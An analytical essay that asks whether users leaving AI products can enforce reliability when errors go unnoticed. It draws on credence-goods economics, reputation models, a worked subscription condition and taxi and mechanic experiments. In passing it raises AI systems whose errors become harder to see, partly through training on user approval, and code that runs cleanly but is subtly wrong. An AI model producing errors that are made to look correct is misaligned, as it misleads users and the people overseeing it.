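# Can users who leave an unreliable AI product discipline its maker when the errors are hard to notice?

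## Why would customers leaving make AI more reliable, and what has to go right?

Market discipline is the pressure on a seller to keep quality up because poor quality loses customers. It is a large part of the usual explanation for why most restaurants serve edible food. Many people expect it to work on artificial intelligence too, because a company whose product makes too many mistakes would lose users to one whose product makes fewer. This depends on users noticing the mistakes. Some AI errors are obvious, but others look just like correct work, and a user who cannot see an error has no reason to leave over it.

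Google's search engine has supplied examples of both. In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, short AI-written summaries above the ordinary list of links, to everyone in the United States. Fortune (2024) reported that users quickly noticed some absurd ones. One overview recommended running with scissors as good cardio, another praised the minerals in rocks, and the most famous advised mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce. These were visible failures, meaning failures that are obvious when they happen, such as a crash, a failed test or an absurd answer. People posted screenshots, along with many fakes, and Google reacted within weeks. Its *AI Overviews*, a blog post explaining the episode, mentions more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions and limits on the use of satire and forum posts.

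In January 2026 the Guardian reported a different kind of error in AI Overviews, this time in answers to health searches. A search for the normal range of liver blood tests returned "masses of numbers, little context", as Tom's Guide's *We work to make broad improvements* quotes the newspaper, with no allowance for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Some of the ranges differed substantially from accepted medical guidance, according to International Business Times UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*, so someone with serious liver disease could conclude that their results were normal and put off seeing a doctor. Liver disease can advance without obvious symptoms, so the patient might not notice the mistake for a long time. Experts also objected to advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat foods, which Anna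 Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called "completely incorrect". The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, logged the case in its public monitor of AI incidents as *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026).

The liver-test summaries gave plausible lists of numbers, which users are unlikely to screenshot and post. They were silent failures, outputs that are wrong or off-target but look acceptable and trigger no error message or failed check. It took a newspaper and a panel of specialists to find them, although Google had said in 2024 that it had tightened its protections for health questions. Google's repair was also narrower than after the glue episode, when it wrote that it does not simply fix queries one by one. This time it removed the summaries only for the phrases the newspaper had flagged, Android Authority reported, though Google maintained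 that it also works on broad improvements.

### Leaving and complaining

Albert Hirschman's 1970 economics book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* named two ways disappointed customers respond. Exit is a customer's decision to stop using or paying for a product. Voice is a complaint, correction, rating or report from a customer who has not necessarily left. Hirschman wanted to know which of the two would get managers to act when a firm's quality had slipped for a reason they could fix.

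Customers who leave (exit) hurt the firm more than customers who complain (voice), but they tell it less about what went wrong. The financial journalist Roger Lowenstein (2025) illustrates this in an essay on the book with an overcooked hamburger. A customer who complains to the waitress has told the restaurant what is wrong, while one who stops coming may have left because of the hamburger or for some other reason. Lowenstein adds that a customer who leaves gives up the chance to complain, while one who complains can complain again and still leave later. Where leaving is easy, as with a brand of detergent, few people bother to complain. Chatbots are probably similar, at least for casual users who pay nothing and can open a rival's website in another tab.

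Hirschman also saw that exit works only in the right amount. If every customer left at the first slip, the firm would go under before it could recover, but if none left, it would never learn of the slip. The firm needs alert customers who warn it by leaving, and inert ones whose continued payments keep it running while it fixes the problem. When a failure is silent, even demanding customers don't notice it, so they don't leave over it and the firm gets no warning.

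### Three kinds of goods

How much customers can notice depends on what they are buying. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson divided goods into search goods, whose quality buyers can establish before the purchase (the colour of a shirt), and experience goods, whose quality they learn through use (the taste of tinned tuna). Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot fully judge even after using them. Their example was the removal of an appendix. The patient recovers whether or not the appendix was diseased, and finding out whether it was takes additional, expensive information.

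*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck et al.) distinguishes two ways economists have since used the term "credence good". The first covers goods such as car repairs, where customers do not know what they need but can observe how well off they are afterwards. The second covers goods such as organic food or tuna caught without harming dolphins, where customers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it. AI products raise both problems. A person who asks a chatbot how to contest an eviction does not know what a good answer would contain. A person who asks for a faithful summary of a 200-page document knows what they want but cannot tell whether they got it without reading the document.

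Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, point out that the customer of a repair shop can observe only whether the problem still exists. They also note that the difficulty may vanish for a customer who can do the diagnosis, such as a patient with medical training. So the label belongs to a use and a user, and one chatbot can fall into every class in the course of an afternoon:

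| What the user asks for | What the user can find out | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|
| A friendlier version of an email | Almost everything, by reading it before sending | Close to a search good |
| Code that must run | Whether it runs, within minutes | Experience good |
| Code that must resist attack | Little, until someone attacks it | Credence good for most users |
| A summary of a long document | Whether it reads well; accuracy only by reading the document | Credence good unless the user does the reading |
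| Medical or legal advice | Perhaps how things turned out, seldom whether the advice was right | Credence good for a layperson |

Even when code has to run, users can't always tell whether it is right by running it. In *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Jamie Twiss described asking several versions of ChatGPT to fix a program that referred to a column missing from its data. No change to the code could supply the missing data, so a good answer had to say so. Older versions tended to point to the missing column or add defensive checks. Twiss complained that newer assistants fail less obviously, producing code that runs cleanly but is subtly wrong. The test was small and AI models have changed a lot since, so it is weak evidence about whether coding assistants are getting better or worse. But it shows how a product can move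 from experience good towards credence good without buyers changing how they judge it. If wrong code used to crash, a clean run was decent evidence that the code was right, and buyers can keep relying on that evidence after it has become weaker.

### The case that the market will do it

There is a serious argument that commercial pressure will make AI reliable, or even safe in a much stronger sense. One version, called "Alignment by Default Market", is that companies competing to build useful, reliable and harmless products will solve alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what people intend) as a by-product, without special coordination or regulation, even if today's ordinary training methods fall short. Its author gives rough probabilities of 15% that ordinary methods are enough, 30% that they are not but market incentives close the gap, 20% that alignment takes conventional government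 policy, and 35% that it takes something more unusual. The first two figures imply a 45% chance that no regulation is needed, and market incentives account for two-thirds of that chance.

A sceptic asked what customers could add, since the researchers who build these systems already have their own survival as a reason to be careful. The best answer is probably that customers provide information, because they use a product in ways its maker never tried. Google conceded this in its post on the glue affair, saying that for all the testing before launch, there was "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". Deployment feedback is what a developer learns from a released system through complaints, ratings, usage data and cancellations. It can improve a product even when its makers already mean well.

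Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the commercial argument more forcefully in 2023. Even a company that cares only about winning the race to build highly capable AI has to deploy what it builds, he argued, and society cares a great deal about safety. Nobody will let a company release a system that people believe has a 10% chance of destroying humanity, and no business will run its operations on a model that might break the law. The main limit on making money may therefore be the ability to show that the system is aligned, in which case a company that wants to win should invest heavily in alignment. Aschenbrenner expected the public response to be clumsy, as it was to covid, but intense enough to block a product whose safety was in doubt.

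In that argument, customers supply only some of the pressure on AI companies. Much of the rest comes from governments, journalists, company boards and employees, who could use tests that detect more than a consumer would. Aschenbrenner also argued that current alignment methods depend on human supervision, and that people will be unable to supervise systems whose output is too complicated for them to follow, such as a hundred thousand lines of code. If he is right, customers won't be able to judge that output either.

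Barnett (2024), in *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*, argues more broadly that consumer preferences and regulation already shape the values of products such as GPT-4 more than the developers' personal values do. Companies usually cater to what their customers want, and those that do not generally lose out to competitors that do. Barnett sees no strong reason to expect this to stop as the systems improve. The argument assumes that someone solves the technical problems of alignment, so it addresses which values companies will try to give their systems, not whether they will succeed. Barnett also notes that training AI costs so much less per user at large scale that the industry may end up with very few firms, which would make it harder for competition to displace any of them.

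Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* argued that a reputation for safety was helping Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, win large corporate customers from OpenAI. One would expect corporate buyers in particular to reward reliability, since they can pay people to test a product before committing to it. But in Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted that balancing safety against commercial pressure was difficult.

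The main reply to all of these arguments is that although safety sells, a product only has to appear safe to the buyer. Companies will fix whatever prevents a sale, but they earn nothing by fixing problems that buyers cannot see or that nobody has yet seen. A firm that has dealt with every problem its customers raised may also come to believe that its system is safe, and spend less on looking for others. On this view, market pressure can still correct obvious errors like the glue on the pizza, but its success there is little evidence that it will correct errors that are harder to notice, like those about the liver tests.

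### Five links

For a departing customer to make a product more reliable, five things have to happen in order:

1. A failure occurs.
2. The user notices it.
3. The user blames the product.
4. The user has a better alternative and leaves for it.
5. The company reads the departure correctly and fixes the cause.

Customers leave because of failures they have experienced, so the threat of their leaving can't correct a failure that hasn't happened yet. This hardly matters when a failure is frequent and does little harm, since a few people get a bad recipe and the recipe improves. When a failure is rare and very harmful, customers can leave only after the damage is done. Aschenbrenner's system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity could satisfy every customer until the disaster happened, so that part of his argument has to rely on governments and outside tests.

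Silent failures weaken the pressure on an AI product's maker because users don't leave over errors they don't notice. We can say fairly exactly how often users must notice errors before reliability becomes profitable for the maker.

Customers may blame the wrong cause even when the harm is obvious. In *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, Winand Emons observes that new brake shoes work just as well whether or not the old ones were faulty, and that a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even if it was in perfect condition at the last check-up. The outcome therefore doesn't prove whether the service was good. For customers leaving to make AI more reliable, they must be able to trace a harm to the product that caused it, a condition called attribution that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have also stressed for AI. A patient whose liver disease is discovered a year late is likely to blame the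 disease or the doctor before a search result they read once and forgot.

The user also needs somewhere better to go. Hirschman described a market in which every brand has the same hidden fault. Customers switch between brands looking for an improvement that does not exist, and each firm gains the others' disappointed buyers, so no firm is under much pressure to change. Competition can even help the sellers, because customers who are busy switching do not organise to complain. This could happen with AI models, since their makers use similar methods. Bundling can make leaving harder too. Someone annoyed by AI Overviews would have to give up Google's search engine, which they may otherwise like.

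Last, the company has to understand why some people left and others stayed. In the post about the glue, Google also reported that users were more satisfied with search results that included AI Overviews. That may well be true, and satisfaction may be a fair measure of how useful the feature is for most questions. But it doesn't reveal errors that users haven't noticed, since a patient falsely reassured by a wrong range for a liver test is also satisfied until the error comes to light.

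Losses compound across the steps between a failure and its repair. If, for illustration, half of all cases drop out at each of the four steps after the failure itself, one failure in sixteen ends in a repair. A company with hundreds of millions of users may need only a small share of them to react, though, and one angry customer with a screenshot can have as much effect as thousands who leave quietly. Google's repairs after the glue episode came from complaints, or "voice," and nothing in its account indicates that anyone had stopped searching. Users who complain don't have to look for an alternative, and the company has to guess much less about what went wrong. But people have to notice a failure before they can complain about it, just as they do before leaving.

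## How much detection does it take before reliability pays?

A company that cuts quality saves money at once and loses customers later. Since the early 1980s economists have been working out when the loss outweighs the saving. Their models differ a good deal in how much buyers can see.

### What buyers see in the standard models

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, assumed that buyers can't judge a product before paying, but that if a firm cheats one of them, all of them know by the next period and stop buying from it. They showed that even this much detection doesn't keep firms honest in a perfectly competitive market. Firms there sell at cost, so a firm makes no profit on future sales and loses nothing when its customers leave. It does better to sell shoddy goods once at the price of good ones. Firms will supply good quality only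 if they can charge enough above cost that the future profits they would lose exceed the gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compared this premium to "protection money". A price war between AI companies could therefore make their products less reliable, even if users noticed every error.

Klein and Leffler also observed that a firm with growing demand needs a smaller premium, because it has more future sales to lose. This should reduce the premium AI companies need, since they expect a lot of growth. But the premium has to be larger if buyers talk to each other less, if they forget the cheating, or if newcomers who haven't heard about it keep arriving.

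In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983), buyers find out about quality late, so a seller can profit by cutting it until they notice. A 1980 working version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gives a simple formula for the case where a firm's reputation today is its quality last period. The premium must equal r times the saving from cutting quality to the legal minimum, where r is the interest rate over one period. Shapiro then added a chance γ that buyers fail to observe the true quality even after the purchase, as may happen with safety features. The premium becomes r/(1 − γ) times the saving. Here 1 − γ is in effect the detection rate, so if buyers detect a tenth of what they should, the premium has to be ten times as large. With a saving of $5 and an interest rate of 1%, the premium rises from 5 cents to 50 cents. This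 is still small, which suggests that a patient seller with frequent repeat customers can stay honest under fairly poor detection.

In *Reputation and Competition*, Hörner (2002) assumed that buyers see much less. They know only their own results, firms' prices and whether a firm has existing customers, and a bad result may just be bad luck. After a long run of good results, a monopolist's customers are so sure of it that they put the next bad one down to luck, so the monopolist can get away with slacking. Competition removes this problem because customers then judge a firm against its rivals rather than on its own. In the equilibria Hörner concentrated on, they leave after a single bad result. Hirschman had treated departing customers as a warning to a firm whose quality had already fallen, while Hörner showed that the threat of their leaving can prevent the decline.

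The long-run premium in Hörner's basic model is the cost of effort, times the interest rate, divided by the quality of monitoring. Monitoring is good when effort makes a large difference to the results customers see. If customers see the same results whether or not the firm makes an effort, no premium is large enough to motivate effort. Hörner cautions that the basic argument breaks down if switching is costly, and that where buyers know little and firms have only limited and costly control over quality, "competition per se is unlikely to make a difference". Many uses of AI seem to fit that last description, since users often can't judge the answers and developers have only partial control over what their models get wrong.

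### A condition for an AI subscription

We can combine these ideas into one condition. A customer pays for an AI product by the month. When quality is high, the company earns a margin of m a month on this customer, after paying for that quality. It could save c a month by cutting quality, for instance by using a cheaper model. The chance that a customer meets a failure in a given month is f_H if quality is high and f_L if it is low. Users notice a fraction d of failures, and a user who notices one leaves with probability s, so the company loses a fraction h = f × d × s of its customers each month because of failures. A dollar next month is worth δ today, after allowing for interest and for customers who leave for unrelated reasons.

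A customer of the good product brings in m this month and is still there next month with probability 1 − h_H. Adding up all the months gives the customer's value to the company:

V = m / (1 − δ + δh_H)

If the company cuts quality for a month, it gains c. The chance of losing the customer rises by h_L − h_H, and losing the customer costs δV. High quality therefore pays when c ≤ δ(h_L − h_H)V, or, dividing by m, when

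c/m ≤ δ(h_L − h_H) / (1 − δ + δh_H)

A company that considers cutting quality for good, rather than for a month, faces the same condition.

As an illustration, suppose δ is 0.97, and each month 50% of the bad product's customers and 10% of the good product's encounter a failure. One in ten users who notice a failure leaves. If users notice 80% of failures, the company loses 0.8% of its customers a month with the good product and 4% with the bad one. A customer who brings in $10 of margin a month is worth about $265, and the extra risk of losing that customer with the bad product costs the company $8.22 a month. The company will therefore spend up to about 82% of its margin on quality. If users notice only 10% of failures, that figure falls to about 13%.

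| Failures that users notice | Customers lost per month, good product | Customers lost per month, bad product | Most the company will spend on quality per $10 of margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 5.0% | $9.77 |
| 80% | 0.8% | 4.0% | $8.22 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 2.5% | $5.57 |
| 20% | 0.2% | 1.0% | $2.43 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.5% | $1.25 |

The more a reliability improvement costs, the larger the share of failures users have to notice before it pays. If the better product costs an extra $1 for every $10 of margin, it pays once users notice about 8% of failures. If it costs an extra $5, they have to notice about 44%.

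How often a failure occurs matters as much as how often customers detect it, because only the product f × d × s counts. A failure that few customers ever meet puts little pressure on the company even if it is obvious. A more patient company would spend more. With δ at 0.99 instead of 0.97, the company in the bottom row would spend $3.60 rather than $1.25. The condition also leaves out new customers. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, found that high-quality firms end up larger both because fewer dissatisfied customers leave and because word of mouth brings in more new ones. Word of mouth therefore adds to the reward for quality, though it also depends on what people notice.

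Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025) derive the same kind of condition in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, using a model of AI agents that buy answers from model makers, check them and resell them to users. In their model, the user sees every hallucination (a false answer or a false claim to have done something) and leaves for good after the first, so d and s both equal 1. Iyidogan and Ozkes conclude that agents will check more carefully when more of their users have a lot to lose from an error, and that AI sold in markets such as law and medicine will be better verified and more expensive.

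I expect that to hold for a law firm whose lawyers check the citations. It's much less convincing for a tenant or a patient, who has a lot at stake but can't recognise a wrong answer. If such users notice a tenth of hallucinations, an agent that skips the checks loses roughly a tenth as many customers as it would if they noticed them all.

The saving c can be large. A provider can silently send requests to a cheaper model, and a customer who gets a bad answer can't tell whether the cause was the cheaper model or bad luck (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, 2026). In the paper's benchmark data, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 61% of tasks and cost about 3.4 times as much as the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on 50%.

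Leaving can backfire if the client pays by results. For a fixed number of pass-or-fail tasks, the cheapest way to reward effort is to pay only if every task succeeds. But if the client quits after the first failure, the contract always ends with a failure and the provider is never paid, so it might as well use the cheap model. Velasevic and colleagues propose tying payment to a running statistical test of which model the client seems to be getting, which preserves the incentive no matter when the client stops. The client needs a bigger budget when the two models are harder to tell apart, though, and still needs a way to score the answers.

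### Making errors rarer or harder to see

Users can compare two products only by the errors they notice. Suppose product A gets 5% of answers wrong and its users notice 10% of the errors, while product B gets 2% wrong and its users notice 50%. A's users notice an error in 0.5% of answers and B's users in 1%. A looks twice as reliable as B, although it makes two and a half times as many errors. Customers who choose the product with fewer noticed errors will therefore choose A, the less reliable one.

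A company can therefore halve its noticed failures by halving its errors or by making them half as likely to be noticed, and it keeps the same number of customers either way. In the subscription example, the low-quality product loses 0.5% of its customers a month if users notice 10% of its failures, while the high-quality product loses 0.8% if users notice 80% of its failures. The right-hand side of the condition is then negative, so the company would choose the low-quality product even if the high-quality one cost nothing extra.

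Nobody at the company has to intend to hide errors. Training a model on users' approval could make them harder to see by accident.

Even when two products' errors are equally easy to notice, a single user is slow to learn which product is more reliable. Suppose a user wants to tell a product with 5% errors from one with 2%, with a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none and an 80% chance of finding the real one. If the user notices every error, this takes about 585 queries to each product. If the user notices only 20% of errors, the observed rates fall to 1% and 0.4%, and the comparison takes about 3,020 queries to each. At ten queries a day to each product, that is two months in the first case and ten months in the second, by which time both companies may well have changed their models.

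Users who pooled their experience could collect 3,020 queries very quickly, and Klein and Leffler in effect assumed that users do pool it. Pooling removes the noise but doesn't help with errors that nobody noticed. When A's errors are harder to see than B's, more data makes everyone more confident in the wrong ranking.

### Can a few careful users protect everyone else?

Few people look closely at what they buy, yet many markets work well enough. Schwartz and Wilde (1979) explained why in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information*, and people have used their explanation ever since to argue against regulating consumer contracts. In a mass market, it costs firms too much to identify the careful customers, so they offer everyone the same deal. If enough customers compare deals, firms compete for them, and the customers who never compare also benefit.

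They illustrated this with a shop that has 100 customers, half of whom can tell a good widget from a bad one. The shop wants to sell the good widgets to the experts and the bad ones to everyone else at the same price, so it puts 50 of each on the shelf. But the other customers choose at random and take about 25 of the good widgets, which leaves too few for the experts. If the shop puts out 75 good ones, the random choosers take even more of them. The shop can't cheat the ignorant customers without running short of good widgets for the experts, so some shops will probably sell only good widgets and others only bad ones, at different prices.

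In one of Schwartz and Wilde's numerical examples, a third of customers comparing prices is enough to produce a competitive price. Under the subscription condition, an informed minority of that size has a weaker effect on quality. Suppose a tenth of customers are experts who notice 80% of failures, the rest notice 10%, and everyone gets the same product. The company will then spend up to about 20% of its margin on quality, compared with 13% if there were no experts. If a third of customers are experts, it will spend up to about 36%. The experts therefore help the other customers roughly in proportion to their share of the business. That share can be larger than their share of customers, since large companies can afford to test what they buy. If the expert tenth accounted for half of the margin and half of the cost of quality, the company would spend up to about 47%.

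In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) tested the idea on software licence agreements. They followed the web browsing of 45,091 households for a month and looked at visits to 66 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence, and most of those didn't stay long enough to read much of it. They also estimated that including one buyer-friendly term, for maintenance and support, would cost a seller more than losing every informed customer, and probably still would if there were ten times as many of them.

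I wouldn't apply that figure directly to AI. People have far more reason to read an answer they asked for than a software licence, so the informed share must be higher. But with AI too, an informed minority can exist and still be too small to matter.

Experts can do much more if they publish what they find, because other customers can then act on it. The specialists who examined Google's liver-test summaries for the Guardian protected patients who would never have spotted the problem, though only for the searches the newspaper had flagged. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the everyday reliability of competing AI products is already "fairly transparent", because benchmarks measure hallucinations and reviewers document problems such as unreliable code. It makes an exception for some slower harms, such as chatbots gradually reinforcing a user's delusions.

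This argument is good for failures that a benchmark can measure and that affect most users alike, but it is weaker for someone with unusual needs. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) shows that average benchmark scores can be a poor guide to the reliability a particular user gets, because a system's errors may cluster in certain tasks. Two products with the same average can differ greatly in reliability for a person whose work falls in one of those clusters, and someone for whom errors have serious consequences may care more about rare extreme failures than about the average.

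The protection also depends on everyone getting the same product. Schwartz and Wilde acknowledged that it disappears if firms can tell sophisticated customers from the others, which they thought was most likely where a seller deals with each buyer individually, as a car dealer does. An AI company is like the car dealer in some ways. It produces a new answer for every request, often knows who is asking, and can choose a model for each request. It could give its best model to people who seem likely to check and a cheaper one to everyone else. That is only a possibility, but companies openly offer paying customers stronger models than free users get, so a glowing review from an expert who pays for an expensive plan may be a poor guide to what a free user will get.

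Many AI errors are also private. If a lawyer finds that a chatbot's summary of a client's contract left out an important clause, that doesn't tell a small business owner whether the chatbot summarized a different contract correctly. The lawyer may leave, which hurts the company, but the business owner is no better off unless the company can trace the mistake to a general cause and fix it. A reviewer could help people choose a product by publishing error rates for contract summaries, but each person would still have to check the summary of their own contract.

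Hirschman also described the case where rivals all have the same hidden fault. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the mistakes of many models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one set of results and 60% in another, at least roughly double the rate expected by chance. More accurate models tended to agree more on their errors, which is worrying because a careful buyer would switch between those models.

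AI models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini predict the answers to 568 questions, and the errors of any two models had an average correlation of about 0.77. It puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the correlation between models presumably comes from events that would have surprised anybody, but so does some of the correlation between human forecasters.

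It is less clear whether users could spot shared errors by how unsure the models are. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four got six of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to repeat it when asked again, so the user would have had little warning. This finding rests on only a dozen shared wrong answers, and the overlap was not statistically significant.

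All three studies used models that newer ones have since replaced, and none found that rival models make all the same mistakes. Even if two models agree 60% of the time when both are wrong, they give different answers the other 40%, and often only one of them is wrong. So an informed buyer can still gain by switching, and comparing two models will catch some errors. But on errors the models share, switching won't help an expert, and a user who checks one chatbot against another will get the same wrong answer twice.

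## What happens in markets where buyers cannot judge what they bought?

Mechanics, dentists and taxi drivers sell to customers who often can't judge the work, so their markets give some idea of what to expect when users can't judge an AI's answers. Economists have studied these markets by running laboratory experiments and by sending undercover customers to real businesses.

A car mechanic diagnoses the problem and also sells the repair, which makes three kinds of cheating possible. Under-treatment is a repair too small to solve the problem. Over-treatment is a repair that solves it but includes work the car didn't need. Overcharging is billing for work the mechanic never did. An AI company could similarly give a hard legal question to a cheap model that gets it wrong, run an agent for an hour on a one-minute task and bill for the hour, or charge for its best model while using a weaker one.

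Dulleck and Kerschbamer's 2006 paper brought earlier theories of these markets into one framework. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017) explain in a survey of later experiments that either liability or verifiability should be enough for sellers to provide the right treatment. Liability means the seller has to solve the customer's problem. Verifiability means the customer can see which treatment they received, though not whether they needed it. A mechanic who hands over the old brake pads with the bill offers a form of verifiability.

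### A market with four sellers and four buyers

Economists usually test this theory with a simple game. Four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and only the seller can tell which. Solving it is worth 10 to the buyer. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. Sellers post a whole-number price for each treatment, and each buyer then chooses a seller or earns 1.6 by staying out of the market. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) works out what selfish, rational players would do if a seller with no customers earns nothing.

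With no rules, a seller earns the most by giving every buyer the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one. Buyers expect this, so they assume the treatment has only a 50% chance of solving their problem, which makes it worth 5 to them on average. Buying at price p leaves them with 5 − p, which is better than staying out of the market only if p is 3 or less. Sellers need more than 2 to make a profit, so the price settles at 3.

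With verifiability, sellers must charge the posted price of the treatment they used, and they will use whichever treatment earns them more. A seller who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one makes 1 either way, so has no reason to pick the wrong one. Buyers can then expect the right treatment at an average price of 5, which leaves them 5. They would keep only 3 with a seller who always used the expensive treatment at 7, and 2 with one who always used the cheap treatment at 3. Sellers with equal markups therefore win all the customers.

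With liability, sellers have to solve the buyer's problem, but they can bill a cheap treatment as an expensive one and always do. The right treatment costs them 4 on average, so competition brings the price down to 5. Overcharging does no harm here because buyers expect it and the price already allows for it.

| Rule | What sellers do | Price | Each buyer earns | Each seller earns | Whole market |
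|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cheap treatment for everyone, billed as expensive | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Verifiability | Right treatment, honest bill | 3 or 7 | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Liability | Right treatment, always billed as expensive | 5 | 5 | 1 | 24 |

The 12 lost without rules comes entirely from under-treatment. On average, two of the four buyers have a big problem, and each goes without a solution worth 10 that would have cost only 4 more to provide.

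Suppose the same people play 16 rounds and buyers can recognise sellers who cheated them. Erlei and Meub argue that this shouldn't reduce cheating if everyone knows when the game ends. Sellers will cheat in the last round whatever happened before, so they gain nothing from honesty in the round before that, and so on back to the start. Dulleck et al. found a possible exception when buyers can choose among sellers. A buyer can reward a good seller at no cost by returning, even near the end, and this can sustain fairly good treatment in the first nine rounds.

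### What people did when they played it

Dulleck et al. had 936 students play the game for 16 rounds and paid them an average of about €14 each. They switched four features on and off to make 16 versions: liability, verifiability, competition (buyers could choose among four sellers instead of getting one at random) and reputation (buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before). Sellers who didn't trade also earned 1.6 in this experiment. Theory therefore predicted that nobody would trade without rules or competition, since a seller would earn at most 1 from a buyer.

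| | Neither competition nor reputation | Reputation only | Competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No liability or verifiability** | | | | |
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 63% | 73% | 85% |
| Big problems under-treated | 53% | 56% | 73% | 64% |
| Overcharging, where possible | 88% | 62% | 79% | 62% |
| Average price paid | 7.1 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Average buyer's earnings | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
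| Share of possible gains achieved | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| **With verifiability only** | | | | |
| Share of possible gains achieved | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| **With liability only** | | | | |
| Share of possible gains achieved | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |

Without rules, sellers treated buyers better than the theory predicted. About a quarter of the sellers in the basic version of the experiment gave every buyer the right treatment in all 16 rounds, although they would have earned more by cheating. But the average buyer earned less than the 1.6 they would have had by staying out of the market.

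Competition lowered prices and brought in more buyers, but it didn't get them better treatment. Under-treatment was 73% with competition and 53% without. The difference was not statistically significant in the 2011 paper, though Kerschbamer and Sutter's survey later called it significant. *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013), another laboratory experiment, found significantly more fraud when sellers set their own prices than when prices were fixed. It concluded that falling prices made sellers compete less on quality. This fits Klein and Leffler's argument that firms need prices above cost to keep quality up.

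Reputation made buyers more willing to trade but did not improve the treatment they received. Dulleck et al. suggest that it may have hurt buyers by making them too trusting. It did reduce overcharging, perhaps because billing honestly was a cheaper way to please customers than treating them properly. At the most common prices, 6 and 8, billing honestly cost the seller 2, while treating a big problem properly cost an extra 4. Buyers in this experiment knew only how sellers had treated them, not how they had treated others. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that Mimra and colleagues found no significant difference in under-treatment when buyers could see everyone's experiences.

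Verifiability alone had almost no effect. Sellers rarely posted the equal markups that were supposed to keep them honest, and often over-treated when they did. Dulleck et al. think some sellers disliked earning less than their customers. For example, at prices of 4 and 8, a seller earns 2 from either treatment, but a buyer with a small problem earns 6 from the cheap one and 2 from the expensive one, so a seller who wants equal earnings will choose the expensive one. Verifiability seems to have helped more when buyers could also choose and recognise sellers, but the market still achieved less than half of the possible gains.

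Liability worked far better than anything else, but sellers in the game had no way to leave a problem unsolved. Outside the game, a customer may have to prove that the seller failed.

These participants were students, and professionals might behave differently. A later experiment compared 96 car mechanics, acting as sellers, with 140 students. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that both groups responded to the rules in much the same way, though the mechanics over-treated more, at least at first.

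### Buyers could see the worst failures

Reputation had a better chance of working in this game than it would in many uses of AI, because buyers saw their earnings after every round and knew at once if their problem remained unsolved. In the versions with random pairing and no liability, buyers traded in the next round 57% of the time after a sufficient treatment and 32% of the time after under-treatment. Buyers did leave over failures they noticed, but they couldn't recognise the seller who had cheated them, so their leaving mostly hurt other sellers.

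Overcharging was harder to see, because a buyer who paid the high price and had the problem solved couldn't tell whether the problem had been big or small. A seller who planned to under-treat everyone also looked fine to the half of buyers whose problems were small. Dulleck et al. offer this as one explanation for why reputation had less effect in their experiment than in earlier ones by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, where buyers always detected cheating.

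If buyers noticed only a tenth of the problems that sellers left unsolved, a regular customer of a seller who always used the cheap treatment would notice a failure on one visit in 20. About 44% of such customers would notice nothing in all 16 rounds. In the actual game, almost all of them would have had at least one obvious failure.

### Taxis, repair shops and dentists

*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which undercover passengers took 348 taxi rides in Athens. They worked in groups of three, making the same trip in separate taxis at almost the same time. The first passenger gave the destination in Greek, the second also mentioned in Greek that they didn't know the city, and the third said both things in English. Hidden GPS loggers recorded the routes, so the researchers could calculate the correct fares.

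Taxi drivers took both the Greek-speaking and the English-speaking stranger on longer detours than the apparent local. They overcharged the English speaker 23% of the time but the Greek speakers only 6%, according to Kerschbamer and Sutter. Taxi fares follow the same rules all over Greece, so a Greek stranger would probably know them without knowing the streets. The drivers seem to have cheated passengers mostly on what each was unlikely to check. The locals' knowledge didn't protect the strangers, because drivers could tell them apart. Schwartz and Wilde expected informed customers to stop protecting everyone else under this condition.

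Still, 77% of the foreigners paid the correct fare for their route. Athens had about 14,000 taxis, so a driver was unlikely to meet the same passenger again and had little to fear from losing their business. Much of the honesty in these markets seems to come from the sellers' own scruples.

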